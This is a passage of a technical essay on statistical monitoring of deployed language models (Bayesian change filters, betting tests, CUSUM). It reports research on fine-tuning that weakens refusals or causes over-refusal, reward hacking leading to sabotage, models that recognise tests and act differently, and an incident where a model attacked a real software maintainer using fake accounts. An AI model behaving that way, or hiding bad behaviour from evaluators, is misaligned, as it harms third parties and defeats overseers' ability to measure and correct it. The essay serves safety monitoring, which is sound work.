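The filter can learn the rate of a bad segment, but its prior here gives rates below 10 a probability of about five in a million. If the acceptable rate is known to be 10, fifty gaps averaging 0.2 would still be 18 times as probable under "acceptable" as under a bad segment covering all fifty.

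Missing an improvement may be harmless if the monitor counts only failures. But missing a change in either direction matters when the measured rate can be too high or too low, such as how often a model refuses borderline requests. A monitor designed to detect when a model refuses too few requests could miss that the model has started refusing far too many.

### Mixing several kinds of fault

Ross suggests a broader prior or a mixture for such cases but gives no worked example. A mixture assigns a weight $\omega_k$ to each kind of fault the operator wants to detect. If $f_k(y)$ is the probability of the new count under fault $k$, the predictive term for a bad segment and the updated weights are

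$$w = \sum_k \omega_k f_k(y), \qquad \omega_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\omega_k f_k(y)}{w}.$$

Suppose an operator sends 100 borderline requests a day and the model normally refuses 20 of them. Refusing 12 would be too permissive, and refusing 28 would be too cautious. The table compares a prior that includes only the permissive fault with one that gives each fault half the weight, using hazards of 0.01 and perfectly regular data. The entries are probabilities that the model is acceptable:

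| Days since the change | Falls to 12: permissive only | Falls to 12: mixture | Rises to 28: permissive only | Rises to 28: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 95% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 2 | 48% | 65% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 9% | 16% | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | over 99.9% | 8% |

The monitor never detects the rise with the one-sided prior. With the mixture, the probability drops below one half on the third day for both the rise and the fall. For the fall, this is a day later than with the one-sided prior.

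The average cost is smaller than a day. After the first batch with 12 refusals, more than 99.9% of the weight within a segment that began that day is on the permissive fault, and from then on that segment accumulates evidence as fast as if the operator had considered nothing else. The mixture therefore halves the odds of "bad" only once. In general, giving a fault a weight $\omega$ delays its detection by about

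$$\frac{\log(1/\omega)}{\text{average log likelihood ratio per batch}}$$

batches. This comes to about a third of a batch in the example. A fault with a weight of only 5% would take about one and a half batches longer to detect than if it had all the weight, while the other faults would lose almost nothing. It makes sense to include even unlikely faults, because leaving one out can make it undetectable.

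An operator can avoid the two-sided problem by counting harmful compliance and needless refusals on separate sets of prompts, each with its own limit. A mixture prior is still useful for covering both small and large faults. If its components are Beta distributions, the software keeps separate totals for each component at each possible start date, so using two components doubles the work.

### What fine-tuning can do to a model

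Research on fine-tuning suggests which faults to include. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

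The kind of training data made a large difference. In the seven models of the main experiment, three general instruction datasets raised harmful compliance by medians of 15 to 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points, but the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeating the same training with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points, and by up to 26. A developer therefore can't assume that an update is safe because the last one of the same type was. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also cites earlier findings that the damage sometimes reaches its full extent after as few as 100 training examples.

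Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can also cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Other training topics can produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical data, 35% after financial data and 27% after sports data.

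A model can become misaligned even if its training data contain no harmful answers. As Kaplan recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model which had learned reward hacking on coding tasks also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding, including sabotage. Reward hacking means earning rewards by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

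Attempts to reproduce that result have had mixed outcomes. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to reward hack and got overall misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36, averaged over ten measures. Scores did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got consistent reward hacking from several open models but inconsistent misalignment. The overall misalignment rates they list for individual runs were between about 2% and 15%, though one model framed a colleague for misconduct in 71% of trials designed to tempt it.

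Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 1,024 halved a model's compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 48% to 24%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training pushed refusals of such prompts above 20%. A patch for harmful compliance could easily cause this fault, so an operator should expect it.

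Monitoring one overall rate would miss many of these differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions usually used in this research. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible deterioration. Average refusal rates fell by up to 6 points in some models and rose by up to 4 in others. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the training method left much of its network untouched.

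An operator monitoring several behaviours could therefore use a mixture of profiles. One might have a higher rate of harmful compliance, another a higher rate of needless refusals, and a third higher rates of several behaviours, including deception. If the tests use separate prompts for each behaviour and the results are independent given the rates, the probability of a day's results under a profile is the product of one Beta-Binomial term per behaviour. Small increases in several behaviours can then together trigger an alarm.

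The sizes of the increases in these studies are a poorer guide. The researchers chose training that was likely to cause damage and kept the damaged models to study them. A commercial developer tests an update first and should catch most large faults before release, so the faults that reach users will tend to be smaller. OpenAI's August 2026 update, for example, lowered the share of acceptable answers on sexual content from 97% to 91%. A deployment prior should probably put most of its weight on modest increases. Large increases are easy to detect anyway, as the example of a jump to 10% showed.

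### Are these priors arbitrary?

Two careful operators could choose different priors from this evidence, and their monitors would then give different probabilities from the same data. The statistician Geoffrey Vining criticised Bayesian methods in quality improvement on similar grounds in a paper for Helmut Schmidt University's *XIIth International Workshop on Intelligent Statistical Quality Control 2016*. Vining argues that a prior always biases the result. This helps if the prior is close to the truth, but a wrong prior can dominate the data, and analysts often don't realise how strong their prior is. A diffuse prior avoids this, but in Vining's view the Bayesian analysis then offers almost nothing beyond standard methods and requires stronger assumptions.

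In one of Vining's examples, a factory bases its prior on 50 past batches. With plausible variation between batches, Vining's formula implies that new data count as much as the prior after 10 measurements and get 90% of the weight after 90. The factory may be shipping a bad batch while it collects these measurements. Vining thinks strong priors are most defensible for stable, well-understood systems. Deployed AI models are neither stable nor well understood, and results from open models in 2026 may not apply to the next commercial model.

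An operator can at least check how strong a Beta prior is, because it influences the estimated rate about as much as $a+b$ answers would. The defect-rate prior, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, is equivalent to 195 answers, so a single batch of 500 outweighs it. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.2 points would make the prior equivalent to about 4,900 answers, or nearly ten batches.

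A diffuse prior is also less neutral than it sounds when the monitor compares two explanations. If the operator treats every bad rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, every count from 0 to 500 has the same probability of 1 in 501. Ten bad answers are then nine times as probable under the acceptable rate of 1% as under this prior, so the first bad batch counts in the model's favour. The filter updates quickly, and the second such batch multiplies the odds of "bad" by 5, but the vague prior still delays detection by nearly two batches compared with the defect-rate prior.

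The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in *Andrew Gelman on subjectivity in statistics*, argues that choosing a prior is no more subjective than choosing a model for the data or which variables to include. In *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), Gelman calls the feeling that one has to apologise for using prior information "the Bayesian cringe". The point also applies to control charts, because someone has to choose the bad rate assumed by a CUSUM based on likelihood ratios.

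That reply shows that other methods also involve choices, but not that any particular prior is a good one. Ross treats the prior as part of the monitor's design, to be judged by how the monitor performs. An operator can do the same by listing the faults that matter, calibrating a threshold for each candidate prior, simulating every fault with every prior, and comparing the delays and misses. The simulations should include faults that the prior doesn't favour. If no candidate performs well on all the important faults, a method that doesn't need such a prior may be better, as the classical chart was for Ross's first fault when the prior was centred on 20.

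This can reveal a blind spot such as the 76.9% miss rate before the monitor goes into use, but only if somebody thinks to simulate that kind of fault. The operator should therefore add each new kind of incident to the list and rerun the simulations.

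## What test results cannot show about behaviour in use

Even with well-chosen priors, the current-status probability applies only to the kind of answers the operator tests, under the settings used in the tests. The operator really wants to know whether the model is acceptable for its users. To infer that from the test results, they have to assume that:

1. the tests use the same settings as users do
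2. the model treats a test prompt as it would a real request
3. the test prompts resemble what users ask
4. there are enough tests to reveal the failures that matter most.

The filter can't check any of these. If the four are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 81%. A current-status probability of 99% would then guarantee only about an 81% probability of acceptable behaviour in use.

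### Reasoning on and off

Operators often shorten a model's step-by-step reasoning, or switch it off, to save time and money. Kaplan's medical fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B show how much this can matter. The table gives the fall in good answers on self-interest, compared with the version trained only on correct advice, and how often each version gave harmful answers to new medical questions:

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall on self-interest, reasoning on | Fall on self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
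|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12 | 43 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan couldn't distinguish the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved much worse. Training changed the model steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers until that share reached about 90%.

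For the 75% version, a few sentences of reasoning were enough to reduce the fall on self-interest from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was limited to 256 tokens, and most runs hit that limit before finishing. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to help a little, reducing the fall from 23 points to 15, but Kaplan is less confident of this result.

The model didn't seem to be planning to misbehave and then concealing it, since misaligned reasoning came before a good answer in fewer than 2% of the replies Kaplan checked. Reasoning may have protected against misbehaviour because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Or reasoning may have allowed the original safety training to influence the answer again. If the first explanation is right, fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning might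 remove the protection. Kaplan didn't test this, and it is unclear whether larger models would show the same pattern.

An operator who tests only with reasoning on could badly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the 75% version answers medical questions for the public, and a tenth of requests run with reasoning off. The tests would show a harmful answer rate of 2%, but the rate for users would be $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 42\% = 6\%$. The operator should compute a separate probability for each setting in use and check the settings after every release, because a new default, like the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026, can leave the monitor testing a setting that many users no longer have.

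### How well models recognise tests

Models are good at telling tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Within each commercial model family, the newest model did best.

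Typical safety and capability tests can be even easier to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

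Both studies asked the models directly, so they don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted. Some developers instead look for spontaneous remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that, for most of its safety tests, such remarks were about as frequent as in real use, which is mildly reassuring.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that distinguished tests from real conversations in all six open models they studied. At least 94% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of this recognition, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed it.

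### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model complies depending on the context it thinks it is in, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

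Kaplan's results also give little sign that drift depends on how much a question looks like a test. Two judges rated the test questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like a test, but the most test-like questions on self-interest showed no more or less drift than the others.

Other experiments found larger effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests by altering its internal activity. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

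*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) notes that thinking a harmful request is a test may make a model comply more readily, not less, because it expects no real consequences. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. An average over both kinds of test could hide these opposing effects.

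The studies may not contradict each other, since they used different models, tasks and ways of changing or detecting recognition. But even "little effect" can be too much for an operator with a strict limit. In the 500-prompt example, an acceptable model and a bad one differ by only one percentage point.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as simulated.

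Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work, as it would receive during any long task, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

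A monitor that sends only direct questions would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. Kaplan describes a similar 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which extra safety training in chat format made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. If users give a model long tasks, the tests should include long tasks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to consider that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.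 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

Test results can also look worse when a model recognises the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating bad behaviour in a suspected simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling them simulated.

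### A model that behaves well only when tested

Suppose a model behaves badly in use but recognises every test and answers as an acceptable model would. Bayes' rule then gives:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{test results} \mid \text{bad in use, good in tests})}{P(\text{test results} \mid \text{acceptable})} = 1,$$

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times 1 = \text{prior odds}.$$

For example, an operator might start with a 90% probability that the model is acceptable, 5% that it is bad in a way that shows in tests, and 5% that it is bad only in use. Good test results can rule out a model that is bad in tests, but they can't change the 18 to 1 odds between an acceptable model and one that is bad only in use. The probability that the model is acceptable therefore can't rise above about 95%, however long the good results continue. A filter that left out the "bad only in use" possibility would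 give 99.7% after thirty good batches in the 500-prompt example.

Partial recognition weakens the evidence without removing it. The next table assumes that a bad model fails 2% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 1%, like an acceptable model, when it does:

| Share of tests the bad model recognises | Its failure rate in tests | Average batches of 500 needed to raise the odds of "bad" tenfold |
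|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 94 |
| 99% | 1.01% | about 9,100 |

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, a daily monitor would need three months, and if it recognises 99%, the monitor would need 25 years. Making the tests harder to recognise is therefore much more useful than running more of them.

Asking a model to ignore the possibility of a test, or training it not to mention tests, wouldn't ensure that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add optional labels called type hints to their code more often in tests than in normal use. They then resampled the models' reasoning to avoid mentions of tests. In one model, this removed every mention they could detect, but a 7-point difference in behaviour remained. In a smaller replication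 with another model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

### Test prompts or real traffic?

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise than prompts written for testing, and they better reflect what people ask. Williams and colleagues used such tests to forecast how new OpenAI models would behave after release. They took the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test recognition, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

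These forecasts were usually more informative than those from a standard set of difficult prompts. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those from the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts from replayed conversations were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

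Some forecasts were also badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. The real rate was 35 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. Replaying a conversation is especially hard when the model uses tools, because files and websites may have changed since.

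Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use. This study included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats and business traffic. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions. If 30% of traffic is excluded and has a 4% failure rate, while the rest has a 1% rate, the overall rate is 1.9%, nearly double what the developer would measure.

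Outsiders have even less access, but they can replay public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the same study, forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data.

The failure rate in live traffic can change because the users have changed. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and these requests rise from 2% to 4% of traffic, harmful compliance doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of all answers, although the model is the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

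The earlier advice to keep one persistent set of prompts and one fresh set also applies to real conversations. The fresh sample shows how often users currently encounter failures. The operator shouldn't combine it with the stored conversations in one reference, because a shift in users would then look like a change in the model.

Judging real conversations can also take time, and a reviewer might need a week to establish whether medical advice was wrong. If the latest labelled batch is seven days old and gives a 99.7% probability that the model was acceptable then, the probability for today is only 93% with hazards of 0.01 per day. The operator should add each label to the batch for the day the model gave the answer, then rerun the filter from that day. If failures get labelled sooner than good answers, perhaps because users complain, the newest batches will look worse than they are. The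 operator can avoid this by waiting until reviewers have labelled a complete random sample.

### Rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 10,000 answers would be too many. Suppose a rate of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable and 1 in 10,000 is not. By the same calculation that Kaur used for more common failures, the number of failure-free answers needed to shift the odds tenfold is

$$n = \frac{\log 10}{\log\dfrac{1-0.00001}{1-0.0001}} \approx 25{,}600 .$$

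That is about 51 batches of 500, or seven weeks of testing at one batch a day. A single failure then shifts the odds tenfold in the opposite direction, cancelling the effect of all those batches.

The prior therefore has more influence than the data for a long time. If the operator starts with a 10% probability that the failure rate is too high, a day without failures lowers it only to 9.6%, and seven weeks without failures lower it to 1.1%. An operator who started at 50% would still be at 9% after those seven weeks.

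These figures assume that the model doesn't change during the seven weeks. With the filter's usual hazards of 0.01 per day in each direction, the possibility of a new fault offsets much of the evidence from each failure-free day. The probability that the model is acceptable then levels off at about 83%, even after years without a failure. A lower hazard would give a higher figure, but that figure would depend more on the operator's choice of hazard than on the evidence.

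Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large a search for rare failures may need to be. After finding four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious. Most of the scanned transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system, so the result should not be read as a failure rate of four in 481 million.

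### Getting more evidence about rare or hidden failures

An operator can learn more from each test by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures, then correcting for how common they are in real use. If requests of type $k$ make up a share $s_k$ of traffic and the model fails on a proportion $\theta_k$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$\theta = \sum_k s_k\,\theta_k .$$

Suppose all the failures come from one type of risky request, which makes up 0.1% of traffic. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then means the model fails on 10% of risky requests, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means it fails on 1%. About 24 risky prompts without a failure would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, compared with about 25,600 ordinary prompts for the same shift.

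Concentrating tests on risky prompts relies on the operator knowing where the failures are. If the model also failed on 1 in 20,000 ordinary requests, its overall failure rate would be at least 5 in 100,000, and no number of risky prompts would reveal those extra failures. Some of the test budget should therefore go on ordinary requests. The method also requires a good estimate of how common risky requests are, because doubling their estimated share doubles the estimated failure rate.

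Another option is to count near misses, which happen more often than complete failures. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded five stages of an attack, from investigating an outside target to delivering malicious code. If 20% of runs reach the first stage and 1% of those continue to the last, 500 runs will produce about 100 near misses but only about one completed attack, so the near-miss rate is much easier to monitor.

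An update might change how often near misses turn into failures. If that proportion rose from 1% to 10%, completed attacks would become ten times as common even if the rate of near misses stayed the same. In AISI's tests, every model frequently investigated outside targets, but the share of runs in which a model delivered an attack ranged from 0% to 60%. The models also stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

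A developer with access to the model's internals can also look for changes that don't appear in its answers. Kaplan measured internal activity associated with power-seeking in the fine-tuned versions of Qwen. In the version trained on 75% harmful advice, this activity had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful version, even though the model's answers looked normal with reasoning on.

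But harmless training also affects such readings. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking measure without making the model's answers on self-interest worse, and harmful advice then added a further shift about half as large. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of their full range. A developer would therefore need to compare each update with a similar harmless one, and preferably repeat the training.

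Internal readings could help detect a model that behaves well only when tested, because they might differ from an acceptable model's even when its answers don't. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of such models and 20% of acceptable ones. Finding it would multiply the odds of hidden bad behaviour by four, raising its probability in the example above from about 5% to 18%. The 80% and 20% are difficult to estimate because doing so requires models already known to behave differently in tests than in use, and the ones researchers train for this purpose may not resemble a commercial model that has developed the behaviour by accident.

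## When to use a sequential test or change detector instead

To compute the current-status probability, an operator has to assume how often the model breaks and recovers, and how badly it behaves when broken. An operator who can't defend those assumptions, or who has to convince a regulator who would make different ones, can use a sequential test or change detector instead. These methods need no prior on the model's state and limit false alarms directly. However, they suit narrower questions, such as whether a new version behaves differently from the old one, and most handle recovery badly.

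### Testing by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measure evidence as a gambler's winnings. The baseline version and the current version of a model answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions' scores differ. For each prompt, the software does the following:

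1. It feeds the baseline's score $b$ and the current version's score $b'$ to a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts. The outputs lie between −1/2 and 1/2.
2. It updates the gambler's wealth, using a tolerance $\epsilon$ that the operator chose beforehand:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}} .$$

3. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, which is 20 if $\alpha$ is 5%.
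4. Otherwise it retrains the network on all the scores so far and moves to the next prompt.

If the tolerance is zero and the two versions behave alike, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. This limit covers the whole run, so the operator can check after every prompt and stop at any time. The prompts must be independent, so five wordings of one scenario should count as one bet.

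The arithmetic is easy to follow when answers are simply good or bad, because only disagreements between the versions change the wealth. Suppose the gambler stakes a third of it each time. The wealth is multiplied by 4/3 when only the current version answers badly, and by 2/3 when only the baseline does. In the 500-prompt example, a faulty patch raises the daily number of bad answers from five to ten. If the versions fail on different prompts, one day multiplies the wealth by

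$$\left(\tfrac43\right)^{10}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{5} \approx 2.34 .$$

| Days since the patch | Gambler's wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 29.9 |

The alarm comes on the fourth day, one day later than with the switching filter at a 50% threshold. If the patch had been harmless, with five bad answers from each version, the wealth would have fallen by 45% a day.

A gambler who stakes half takes six days to reach 20, but one who stakes 70% loses about half their wealth every day, even though the model has got worse. Li sets the stake to the average past difference divided by the average squared difference, which here is 0.01 divided by 0.03, or a third. Wealth also grows fastest at that stake.

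### The toxicity audits

Richter and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, and saved ten versions along the way. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the answers. With $\alpha$ at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger shifts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

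They also fine-tuned Llama on five sets of ordinary tasks, all of which raised its average toxicity. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, and it was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately "uncensored". With a small tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five every time.

Like the distance measures in the section on references, this test flags improvements as well as deterioration. In nearly every run, it detected a switch from Llama to a better translation model after 100 prompts. An operator who cares only about deterioration can restrict the bets to one direction, as in the example above.

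The tolerance is harder to use. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama's normal answers and its answers with different randomness settings. But their distance estimates kept rising as they used more data, so it isn't clear how much change a given tolerance permits.

The tolerance can also hide rare failures. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ reduces the gambler's wealth on every prompt, including the many on which both versions answer well. With $\epsilon = 0.0038$, this multiplies the wealth by 0.15 over 500 prompts, which more than cancels the daily gain of 2.34. The test would therefore be very unlikely to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and more data wouldn't help. The rate would have to reach about 2.6% before the gambler could expect to profit. Richter and colleagues argue in an appendix that the gambler can profit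 whenever the true distance exceeds the tolerance, but this case is a counterexample, since the distance can be almost 0.01 and the tolerance is only 0.0038.

### Checking an ordinary test again and again

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Richter and colleagues reran the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. It raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test did so in at most 1 of 24, but these counts are too small to show much.

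Li's experiments are more convincing. A rolling test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In simulations for *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a standard 95% bound, recomputed every five samples, wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the permitted limit, compared with 3.3% for a betting-style test.

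### Spending fewer human labels

The examples so far assume that somebody can score every answer. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) covers the case where scoring requires human reviewers, and uses an AI judge to decide which prompts to send them. Its method, SOLD, classifies an update as improved, worsened or changed by no more than a tolerance, and limits the chance of a wrong verdict to $\alpha$ no matter when labelling stops. If both versions give the same final answer, the prompt needs no label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses the simpler question of whether an update is worse by more than a tolerance.

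Zhou and colleagues show that sending reviewers mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure can increase the number of labels a test needs. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. If reviewers rarely see such prompts, each one they do see has to count for many others, and a single surprise could wipe out the gambler's wealth. The gambler must therefore keep every bet small, which slows the test. The standard method, which favors uncertain prompts, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD labels confident cases more often, and it needed fewer labels than the other methods on both real datasets they tried.

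### Restarting after an update or rollback

A betting test compares the baseline with one current version. If the developer replaces that version, the accumulated wealth is evidence about a model no longer in use. Carrying that wealth over to the new version can also delay the next alarm. After thirty good days, the gambler in the example has about one fifty-millionth of a unit left. If a faulty patch then goes live, the wealth takes 25 days to reach 20. A gambler who adjusts the stake would lose less during the good days, but might then be slow to raise it.

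The operator should therefore reset the wealth to 1 at each update. But each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over twenty updates could reach 64%. Feng and colleagues make the same point about medical software, where testing each update at a fixed level gives no guarantee for the whole sequence.

To keep the total at 5%, the operator can give each of the twenty tests a limit of 0.25%. The wealth then has to reach 400, so the alarm in the example comes after eight days instead of four. If the number of updates is unknown, the $k$th test can have a limit of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, since these limits never add up to more than $\alpha$. The twentieth test would then need a wealth of 8,400 and take 11 days. For a product like Cursor's Composer, which can get a new version every five hours, the next release would arrive long before the alarm.

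*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies this kind of restart when a benchmark gains new questions, and gives each version of the benchmark a third of the error budget. The test was weaker just after each restart, but eventually became stronger than a test on the old questions because the larger benchmark supplied more evidence. An operator could also limit the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. According to *e-GAI* (2025), a method called e-LOND does this even when the tests depend on one another in unknown ways, as tests of successive versions probably do.

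After a rollback, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of recovery, so the operator can reverse the hypothesis. The gambler now bets against the claim that the failure rate is 2% or more, and wins when answers are good. If the wealth reaches 20, the operator can declare the restored version acceptable, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. *Where Did the Update Go?* uses this kind of test to certify that an update has few effects outside the area its developer declared. With a 2% limit and a true rate of 1%, the test typically needed 1,070 samples, or about two days at 500 prompts a day. The test needs no prior, but the model must stay the same while it runs.

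### CUSUM charts and run lengths

A CUSUM chart avoids the 25-day delay by never letting the gambler start a day with less than 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

$$M_t = L_t \times \max(M_{t-1},\,1),$$

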